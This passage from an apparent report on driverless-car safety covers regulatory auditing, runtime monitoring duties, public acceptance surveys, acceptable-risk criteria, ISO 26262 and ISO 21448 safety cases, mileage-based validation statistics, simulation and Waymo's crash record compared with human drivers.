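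Some evidence already suggests that auditing the UN rules will be difficult. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, on mismatches in Regulation No. 185. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. These may be drafting faults that the next amendments will fix, but until then two competent authorities could assess the same safety case differently. The EU has also had to explain its own rules, in an interpretation document from the European Commission (2025).

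ETSC, a European road safety group, objected to draft rules that would have let authorities check compliance with another country's traffic laws through an audit alone. It wanted tests on real roads in that country. It also noted that the draft required the vehicle to anticipate hazards but did not explicitly include this in the assessment. A vehicle needs this ability to protect a child hidden behind a van, and a manufacturer can describe it convincingly on paper even if the vehicle performs poorly.

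Systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision are even harder to audit. Japan has asked the UN group to consider such systems. Its paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited insight into their decisions and difficulty in reproducing those decisions or finding the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a system has to rely more heavily on how the whole vehicle behaves.

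The stronger position seems to be a safety case that includes some fixed tests. The tests expose a safety argument that is plainly false, and the argument covers situations outside the test list. The EU's parking rules come close to this, since the authority sets pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios. Comparison remains difficult because it would require regulators to agree on common definitions and publish results. The UN group expects to draft further amendments by January 2028 and finish them by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the present rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

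### From legal duty to monitoring function

Many of these duties can be met only if something detects when they apply. For example, a car cannot stop at the edge of its ODD unless it detects the edge. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while the vehicle drives, whether a safety condition still holds. The UN rules do not prescribe particular monitors, so the last column of the table is an engineering inference from the duties. Some duties need checks across a whole fleet, which no single car can make.

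| Duty | Where it appears | Monitoring function it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Drive only within the ODD and respond when it ends | UN rules; permit limits in California | Compare position, road type, weather and light with the declared limits, and detect when the sensors can no longer measure them |
| Detect and respond to relevant objects | GTR 26 | Compare sensors with one another, and look for objects that vanish or appear without explanation |
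| Do not cause a collision | GTR 26 | Check the planned path and speed against a safe distance, including for places the sensors cannot cover |
| Keep the safety distance the manufacturer has declared | EU parking rules | Measure the gap to people and objects on every side, and check speed against the 30 km/h limit or a lower one |
| Control the risk from system failures | UN rules | Check sensors, computers, brakes and steering for faults, and track which backups still work |
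| Act when the fallback user does not take over | Chinese standard, Level 3 | Check whether the user is available and has responded in time |
| Choose a stopping place that suits the failure | Chinese standard | Assess whether the vehicle can still change lanes and reach the roadside |
| Reach an MRC when one is necessary | UN rules; Texas authorisation | Check that the manoeuvre is making progress, and record a failure to complete it |
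| Drive at least as safely as a careful and competent driver | UN rules; British Act | Compare behaviour and injuries across the fleet with a stated human benchmark |
| Report safety events and correct defects | UN rules; US crash reporting and recalls | Record events, find repeated errors across vehicles, and check whether a repair has worked |

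## What the public expects before it accepts driverless cars

Most of these rules depend on what society considers an unreasonable risk. Surveys and experiments give some evidence of this, although most participants have never been in a driverless car.

### Who would ride

Only 5 percent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), which analyses a Pew Research Center survey. Pew also asked how comfortable people would be in one. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers whether people would want to ride, and Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) covers how likely they are to try a service such as Waymo. The motoring organisation AAA asked about trust and fear, as Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Axios' *Poll* (2026)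 gives results for Denver, where Waymo is preparing to carry passengers.

| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| YouGov | 1,112 US adult citizens, May 2026 | Would you want to ride in one? | 32% definitely or probably, 55% probably or definitely not, 4% already had |
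| YouGov | 1,002 US adults, August 2025 | When would you be comfortable in a driverless taxi? | 11% in any conditions, 29% only in good weather, 53% never |
| YouGov | 1,000 British adults, October 2025 | The same | 12% in any conditions, 22% only in good weather, 59% never |
| Marist Poll | 1,542 US adults, July 2025 | How likely are you to try a self-driving taxi? | 56% not very or not at all likely |
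| Puma | 888 US adults, 2025 | Trust in riding in a self-driving vehicle | 13% would trust it, about 60% afraid |
| Axios | Denver voters who had not ridden, 2026 | How likely are you to ride? | 32% likely, 58% unlikely |

The questions differ too much to average the answers, but in every poll more people are reluctant than willing. The trend is less clear. AAA's figure rose from 9 to 13 percent in a year, but Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the margin of error as 4.4 points, so the rise may be chance. Over a longer period, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell while comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose. People therefore do not seem to object to automation as such. The difference may be partly due to trains having their own tracks.

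Twenty-nine percent of Americans said they would be comfortable with driverless cars only in good weather. In effect, they want a narrower operational design domain (ODD) than that of Waymo, whose Californian permit covers all rain and fog. A robotaxi that drives safely through heavy rain could still lose some passengers' trust.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about them. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of non-riders. Only about 250 respondents can have been riders, so the 40 percent is imprecise, but the error is too small to explain a 35-point gap. JD Power (2024), a market research company, found that 76 percent of robotaxi riders were confident in fully automated vehicles, compared with 20 percent of the general population who had not ridden in one. Among non-riders in cities with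 robotaxis, 34 percent were confident.

People who fear robotaxis are unlikely to book one, which probably explains some of the link between riding and trust. A survey that questioned the same people before and after their first ride could separate this from any trust the ride itself creates.

Living near robotaxis is not enough to convince most people that they are safe. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9 percent of 1,280 residents surveyed in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, considered driverless vehicles safe from crashes. This was the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether respondents distrusted the technology or the way other drivers would react to it.

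The same people gave driverless vehicles a better rating for personal security. Among women, 21 percent considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for Uber or Lyft with a driver. Crashes may still matter more to many women. InsideEVs' *How America feels about robotaxis* reports that 56 percent of women in Waymo's service areas, and 69 percent outside them, worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver.

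### Comparisons with a human driver

In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 65 percent of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7 percent thought the opposite. Asked which was safer to meet at a pedestrian crossing, 61 percent chose the human driver and 11 percent the driverless car. Research on Waymo's crash record suggests that its driverless cars, at least, are safer than human drivers. In the survey, 34 percent expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries in the long run, 21 percent expected a decrease, and 29 percent were unsure.

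*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. In a University of Texas survey, about one in five Americans said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. If they act on that willingness, more people will step out in front of self-driving cars and count on them to stop.

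Some expectations have little to do with crash rates. Three in four respondents to the Texas survey wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong. A robotaxi passenger in the back seat cannot do that, and even with controls could do little in the half-second before a collision. About 70 percent of people in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside, according to a Japanese proposal for a marker lamp that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. In YouGov's survey, 71 percent of respondents wanted more regulation.

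### How much safer people want the machine to be

Asking people how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be encourages them to pick a round number. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used a less direct method with 499 people in China. Interviewers randomly assigned each person to answer about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, so nobody had to compare the two.

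Participants saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated each from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers then fitted a line relating the share of people who accepted a risk, A, to the logarithm of its frequency, f:

A = a − b log f

This line gives the frequency that, say, half the participants would accept. Dividing the accepted frequency for human drivers by that for self-driving vehicles shows how many times safer people implicitly want self-driving vehicles to be. For deaths, the ratio was four to five.

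Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of them would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human driving, but only 2.2 from self-driving vehicles. Across acceptance rates from 30 to 80 percent, the ratio of accepted risk from human driving to accepted risk from self-driving vehicles averaged 5.5 for deaths in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it averaged 3.5 in both countries.

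The ratio compares two stated limits, both well below the actual risk on the road. South Korea's death rate was 85 per million, more than eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers and 38 times what they would accept from self-driving vehicles. In China, the actual rate was 376 times the limit for self-driving vehicles. By these standards, today's traffic would be unacceptable too. People travel anyway because they need to, so their stated limits are a weak guide to the risk they will tolerate once a service is useful to them.

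The two groups also read different introductions. Those in the self-driving group were told what self-driving vehicles were and that these vehicles would provide all daily transport in the future, which is a bigger change than a few robotaxis in one city.

Later work supports the direction of the result more firmly than its size. The Chinese figures in the second paper come from the 2019 survey, so they are not a replication. The South Korean sample is new, however, and a further study in that paper again produced a factor of four to five. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, which also found that people demand more safety from an automated vehicle than from a human driver. Evidence for the specific factor still comes largely from studies by Liu and collaborators, yet engineers already use it. *Derivation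 of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey that found the same factor as evidence of what society expects.

Shariff and colleagues attribute the high demands to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement even when it is good. The other is the better-than-average effect. Most people think they drive better than average, so they don't see a machine that beats the average driver as better than themselves. Shariff and colleagues found that people who considered themselves safer drivers demanded more of the machine.

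The second bias cannot explain much of the distrust in the 2026 YouGov poll. The share choosing the human rose only from 65 to 72 percent when respondents compared the driverless car with their own driving instead of an average person's. Most people who distrusted the car already thought it worse than the average driver.

### Mistakes that no human would make

Suppose a driver dazzled by low sun hits a cyclist, and an automated driving system (ADS) hits another cyclist in clear daylight because a pattern on her jacket caused an error in its perception software. Many people would find the second crash more disturbing, even though the injuries are the same.

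Some of that reaction is reasonable. Most adults know roughly when human drivers fail, and can be careful around a car driving into the sun, but they cannot guess which jackets might cause a driverless car to make an error. A strange error is also evidence that the system may have other undiscovered faults, which every vehicle with the same software may share, whereas one driver being dazzled by the sun is little evidence about other drivers.

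The closest experimental evidence comes from two of the studies by Liu and colleagues. In one, 292 Chinese students imagined taking a taxi. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving car, each described as having "the average safety performance of all human drivers". The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust, rather than fear or dread, explained the difference. The other study found the same for acceptable risk, but both trust and negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

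So describing a driverless car as equally safe does not produce equal trust. But the taxi scenario did not describe a particular mistake, and the students may not have believed that the car was as safe as stated. In YouGov's poll, 59 percent of respondents named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, 53 percent named difficulty with unexpected situations, and only 13 percent named overly cautious driving. These results are suggestive, but neither they nor the taxi scenario isolates the effect of an inhuman error. A direct test would ask people to judge the same injury with two different causes, a mistake that a tired driver might make and one that no human driver would.

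The claim is plausible but unproven until somebody runs such a test. The strange cause of the cyclist's injury is a reason to investigate quickly, but not to count the injury twice. A quick investigation requires the operator to record what kind of error occurred as well as who was hurt.

### Four rules for acceptable risk

**Safer than the average driver.** In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that driverless cars must, at minimum, cause less harm than human drivers, according to Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019). The commission also aimed to reduce harm "until it is completely prevented". A single car cannot detect whether it meets the minimum, because a crash rate can be measured only over many kilometres. The operator has to record distance, crashes, injury severity, road type and weather so that it can compare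 the fleet with people driving in similar conditions. Requiring the fleet to be five times as safe would call for the same records but more driving, because the fleet would have to travel five times as far to accumulate the same number of crashes.

The expectation that a driverless car be safer than a careful driver is close to the British standard, so it covers how the car drives as well as the outcomes. A runtime monitor would have to detect when the car is going too fast for what its sensors can cover or braking later than an attentive driver would. The car would also need to record near misses, with enough sensor data for an investigator to work out what a careful driver would have done. Agreeing on how a careful driver would behave is difficult.

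**No group made worse off.** Roads can become safer on average while becoming more dangerous for some people. Suppose 60 car occupants, 30 pedestrians and 10 cyclists are seriously injured in a city each year, and after robotaxis arrive the numbers are 30, 25 and 15. Serious injuries have fallen by 30 percent overall but risen by 50 percent among cyclists.

To apply this rule, the operator must record who was hurt, where and in what light. Even then, a rise from 10 to 15 injuries could be due to chance. Late or missed detections are more frequent than injuries, so comparing their rates for wheelchair users and other pedestrians, for example, could reveal a problem sooner. The car cannot count people it never detected, so counting missed detections requires a second sensor or a person checking the recordings. A strict version of the rule would also forbid a change that prevents many deaths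 if it slightly increased the risk to one small group.

One expectation is that risk will be reduced as far as practicable. British workplace safety law has long used a version of this rule, under which an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the same rule, the manufacturer of an automated driving system would have to fix a known fault if the remedy were affordable, even if the system already drove more safely than humans. Waymo, for example, issued recalls in 2026 despite its good crash record. Monitors would have to catch warning signs that harmed nobody, such as the system detecting a pedestrian half a second late. The operator would also have to record the cause, the possible remedies and their cost, and how long the repair took. The outcome would depend heavily on who estimates the cost, since the manufacturer has an interest in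 a high figure.

Engineers still have to translate any of these rules into limits for parts of the car. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* borrows a method from European railways. The method sets a maximum probability of dangerous failure for the whole vehicle and divides it among the main subsystems, including positioning. This gives each monitor a definite target, but it works only for failures whose probability can be estimated. The calculation leaves out phenomena that nobody has modelled, such as Volvo's problem with kangaroos before it was discovered.

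### Whether to release a system that is only slightly better

According to Liu and colleagues, the policy researchers Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for allowing automated vehicles once they are slightly safer than the average human driver. They reasoned that each year of delay means deaths in crashes that these vehicles would have avoided. Driving on public roads also gives developers experience they can use to improve the system, so an early start could save more lives later.

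Liu and colleagues reply that such vehicles would still cause many crashes, and that the public might overreact and refuse to use them. As a hypothetical example, in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, vehicles that do a tenth of the driving and are 10 percent safer save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. A mature system that does half the driving and is 80 percent safer saves 16,000 a year. The five-year gain would be canceled if early crashes delayed the mature system by about six weeks, and doubled if early experience brought it forward by the same amount.

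The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether releasing driverless cars early speeds up or delays the better system, which opinion polls cannot show. A robotaxi company can fill its cars with the minority who are willing to ride, but it also needs permission from officials, who also answer to everybody else. In YouGov's poll, 51 percent of respondents opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 31 percent were in favour.

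Releasing driverless cars early may also shift risk onto people in the street who, unlike passengers, have not agreed to it. The benefit depends on which journeys robotaxis replace. If passengers would otherwise take a bus or a taxi with a sober professional driver, a robotaxi slightly safer than the average motorist could make their journeys more dangerous.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* that a self-driving car should be perhaps ten times safer than the average human driver before release, because simulations leave out situations that nobody thought to include. That margin leaves room for the safety estimate to be too optimistic. If the true risk is three times the estimate, a car that seemed ten times safer is still more than three times safer, while one that seemed 10 percent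 safer is much more dangerous than a human driver. Even a tenfold average improvement would not protect cyclists if most of the remaining crashes involved them, so the operator of an early fleet would still need to keep crash records for each group of road users and be prepared to restrict the operational design domain when those records worsen.

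## How developers argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer aiming for a car ten times safer than the average human driver has to justify that figure before the car has a long record on public roads. Two international standards guide much of this work. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise even when the car is working as designed.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

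Suppose the image chip in a robotaxi's front camera fails, and the car no longer detects traffic lights. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate this hazard by how badly it could injure somebody, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which a life-threatening failure in a common situation rates C if a driver can normally control it and D if control is difficult or impossible. A robotaxi has no driver, so the hazard rates D. Most low-risk combinations rate below A and are labeled QM, for quality management.

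ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a car would be safe if nothing in it were broken. But a working camera may still be unable to pick out a red light against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers functional insufficiencies like this one, as well as gaps in the specification, such as when nobody has decided what the car should do at a signal it cannot read. The 2022 edition extended the standard to every level of driving automation and to the period after release. ISO's catalogue page lists the standard as due for revision.

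A hazard can seem minor under ISO 26262 but still matter under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues analyzed a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception system misclassifies a road as suitable, the feature may switch on when the driver needs to steer. Because the driver remains responsible, they rated this hazard QM in their ISO 26262 fault analysis. In their ISO 21448 analysis, they found that it could cause severe injuries, so they called for an estimate of the remaining risk.

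### The ISO 21448 method, applied to a low sun

Engineers using ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The entries below are examples for a robotaxi that must stop at red lights.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The sun is high, and the camera reads the signal clearly | The sun is just behind the signal, and the camera does not find the red light |
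| **Unknown** | Glare from a glass building spoils a few images while the car is already stopping | A low sun behind the car shines into an unlit green lamp and makes it look lit |

The two entries in the bottom row apply only to a team that has not thought of them, because a scenario is no longer unknown once engineers have written it down. The aim is to make known hazards less likely to cause harm and to find enough of the unknown ones. A single common hazard can matter more than a thousand rare ones, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) repeats the standard's caution that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk.

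*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the process clause by clause. The process starts with a specification. In this example, the robotaxi drives on city streets by day and must stop at red lights. Engineers then identify the hazard, entering a junction on red, and set an acceptance criterion for it. They may derive the criterion from traffic statistics or from a principle such as reducing risk as far as practicable. Suppose they require collisions caused by sun glare hiding a traffic light to occur less than once in 10 million kilometres.

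Developers then look for triggering conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues use a cause tree, which starts from the hazard and works back to individual causes. In this case, one branch leads from "entered on red" to "did not find the signal", then to "camera image overexposed", and finally to "sun within a few degrees of the signal".

Engineers also need to know how often triggering conditions occur, which is difficult to determine. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), this requires a new type of statistics, with defined units, boundary values and measurement methods. For example, a weather record gives the hours of sunshine, but not how often the sun lines up with a traffic light as seen from the left-hand lane.

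With invented figures, the estimate could look like this:

| | Original design | Treat an unreadable signal as red | Also avoid streets that face the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red signals met with the sun behind them, per million km | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Share at which the car wrongly drives on | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of those with somebody in the way | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
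| Collisions per million km | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The original design would cause a collision every 200,000 kilometres, so the engineers change it. They store the position of every signal in the map and program the car to stop unless the camera confirms a green light. The car now runs a red light only if glare makes the camera mistake it for green. The estimate falls to one collision in 4 million kilometres, which does not meet the criterion. So the engineers narrow the operational design domain (ODD) by making the car avoid most streets that face a low sun, and the estimate falls to one in 20 million. ISO 21448 also allows for handing control to a person, but this car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

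The multiplication assumes that scenarios and triggering conditions are independent. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* includes the standard's requirement to account for the dependence between them. In winter, for example, the sun may be low during the evening rush hour, when junctions are full. If somebody is then in the way half the time instead of a quarter, the estimate doubles to one collision in 10 million kilometres, which leaves no margin.

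Engineers then test for the known hazard by running the camera, the planning software, the brakes and finally the complete car against signals with the sun at different heights. They also drive in varied places to search for hazards that nobody listed. On one drive, a car heading away from the sun might start to pull off at a red light because sunlight makes the green lamp below look lit. Avoiding streets that face the sun would not prevent this, so the engineers would return to the design. Once no risk estimate exceeds its criterion, they evaluate the remaining risk as a whole and decide whether to recommend release. They keep searching for new triggering conditions after the car enters service.

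### A small safety case

Some regulators require a safety case, which organises this work so that someone else can check it. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and includes the reasoning that connects them and the supporting evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree, but a table is enough for the low-sun example.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-hidden signals cause less than one collision in 10 million km | The estimate meets this limit if the claims below are true | The calculation, with rush-hour traffic included |
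| The car stops at a signal it cannot read | The map contains the signal, and only a confirmed green light lets the car proceed | An audit of the map, software tests and track tests |
| The camera mistakes red for green in fewer than 1 in 2,000 low-sun approaches | Trials cover the sun angles and signal types in the ODD | Recorded approaches, checked by people |
| The car avoids four-fifths of low-sun approaches | The route planner calculates the sun's position for each street | Driving logs from different seasons |

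*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) says that an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable should include the identified triggering conditions and metrics such as the number of hours before hazardous behaviour appears.

A reviewer can now look for a fact that would defeat the argument, such as a temporary traffic light at roadworks that is not in the map. If the camera also misses the light in the glare, the car will not stop for it, and the second claim is false. The developer could respond by excluding construction zones in low sun from the ODD, but the car would then have to detect construction zones in low sun.

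Other standards support this stage. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover and the omissions an assessor should look for, but it sets no maximum risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for safety-critical components whose risks can come from the behaviour of an AI model. A developer applying it to the camera software would check whether the training images included enough red lights in front of a low sun. A developer can follow all four standards and still rely on weak evidence, such as an underestimate of how often the sun lines up with a signal.

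### How many miles without a crash are enough

ISO 21448 distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target, a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. One possible target is to drive a certain distance without the hazardous event, and developers can calculate that distance statistically.

If events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which is 5 percent when rn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the probability of seeing none would be less than 5 percent, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

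Testing a fleet's death rate takes a long time because road deaths are rare per mile. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to that level. This would take about 16 months for 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 300 kilometres a day. Showing a rate five times lower in the same way would take them nearly seven years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a preliminary rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles.

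Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck him and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). With two fatal crashes instead of none, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, where n is the number of miles driven. This gives 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate, although Waymo's actual rate may be much lower.

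A fair comparison of deaths has to treat crashes caused by others the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes a further case from August 2026, in which an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of a Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour. A developer might want to leave out such a death because it would be odd to blame the robotaxi, but the human figure includes people who died through no fault of the driver whose car hit them. The national rate also covers rural highways, where robotaxis have driven little. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a comparison of deaths.

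The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when the software changes every few weeks. Strictly, the count should restart with each version, but developers instead argue that the new version is no worse than the last. That claim needs its own evidence.

Narrow claims are easier to test. To support the safety case's claim that the camera misreads fewer than 1 signal in 2,000, the developer needs 6,000 low-sun approaches without a misreading. Collecting them would take about 3 million kilometres of ordinary driving, but crews sent to drive west at sunset could do it much sooner. If the camera misreads one signal, the developer needs about 9,500 approaches in total.

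### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can test for a known hazard such as low sun by driving towards it. They cannot test for a situation nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how often new situations will occur. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) makes this kind of estimate for machine learning, using a method that goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

Imagine a log in which engineers have assigned every observation to a type, such as "cyclist overtaking on the left" or "mattress in the lane". Take one observation out at random. Its type would be new to the rest of the log only if it had appeared exactly once. The share of observations whose type has appeared once is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type:

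P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

where N₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of observations. If the log covers a million kilometres, with one observation per kilometre, and contains 200 such types, the car can expect a new type about every 5,000 kilometres. The 3,000 robotaxis together drive 900,000 kilometres a day, so they would meet about 180 new types on the first day.

Most of these would probably be harmless, because the method counts new types of situation whether or not they are dangerous. The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the types. If they separate blue mattresses from white ones, they will have more types that appear only once. The estimate applies only to more driving of the same sort, so a log from Phoenix reveals little about new situations in a snowy city. The log also omits any object that perception never detected. *Blind-Spot Mass* addresses a related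 weakness by also counting situations that appear in the data too few times for a system to handle reliably.

The number of different types of hazardous surprise also matters. Suppose hazardous surprises occur once every 5,000 kilometres. If there are 200 types and each occurs once in a million kilometres, engineers can find and fix most of them within a few million kilometres. But if there are 20,000 types and each occurs once in 100 million kilometres, fixing 200 of them removes only 1 percent of the risk. Statisticians call the second case a heavy tail. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a heavy tail could make it uneconomic to find enough unknown hazards before release, even when all the evidence on known hazards is favourable.

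### What simulation can and cannot add

In simulation, developers can repeat a scenario with small changes that would be impractical to arrange on the road. They can move the sun half a degree at a time, add a cyclist to each variation, and run them all overnight without endangering anybody. They can also rerun old failures on every new version of the software, which helps with the problem of restarting the mileage count when the software changes. Some tests connect the car's real computer or software to a simulated road.

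A simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If they model how glare overexposes a camera but not how it makes an unlit lamp look lit, the car can pass a million simulated junctions and still fail at a real one. If the simulated camera misses one red light in 1,000 and the real one misses one in 100, more runs will not correct this tenfold underestimate.

To make simulation results credible, developers need to compare them with results from real roads. They could reconstruct 1,000 recorded low-sun approaches in the simulator and check whether the software misses the same signals. Agreement would support using the simulator for similar sun angles with the same camera, but would be weaker evidence for its accuracy on a wet road that reflects the sun from below. Developers also need to check that simulated road users behave realistically, since a simulated driver who always brakes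 in time can make a badly timed turn look safe.

Even an accurate simulator doesn't show how often a situation arises on real roads. It can estimate the probability that a car will run a red light when the sun is behind the light, but developers have to use maps, weather records and real driving to estimate how many such lights the car will meet per million kilometres.

Waymo has driven too few miles to study deaths directly, so it has used simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the system would prevent many deaths of the kind people now cause. But because the sample includes only situations in which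 humans failed, it cannot be used to find crashes that an automated driving system (ADS) might cause and a human would easily have avoided.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the best published record of driverless operation. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
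|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The figures include crashes regardless of fault. The serious-injury rate corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. The rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93 percent below the benchmark, and the rates for cyclists and motorcyclists were 86 and 82 percent below it.

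Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It bases the human benchmark on police records and estimates of distance driven in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

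The Waymo and human crash rates are both based on the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes. If two human-driven cars collide, each counts once, just as a Waymo does when it collides with someone else. Dividing the number of human crashes by human miles would make humans look almost twice as safe. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, used much the same method and covered 56.7 million miles.

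### Objections and replies

Outsiders can check Waymo's assessment of its own safety because its crash reports and mileage are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has made its own comparison with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. This rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers included the doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's count.

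The results differ more for individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo gives more weight to dense streets, where all drivers crash more often, while Teoh and colleagues average over a whole urban area.

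Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but it makes the size of the reduction in San Francisco depend heavily on a model. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash rates per mile are comparable only if the places and operating conditions also match. The evidence that there is a reduction is stronger, because Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half of even the lower benchmark.

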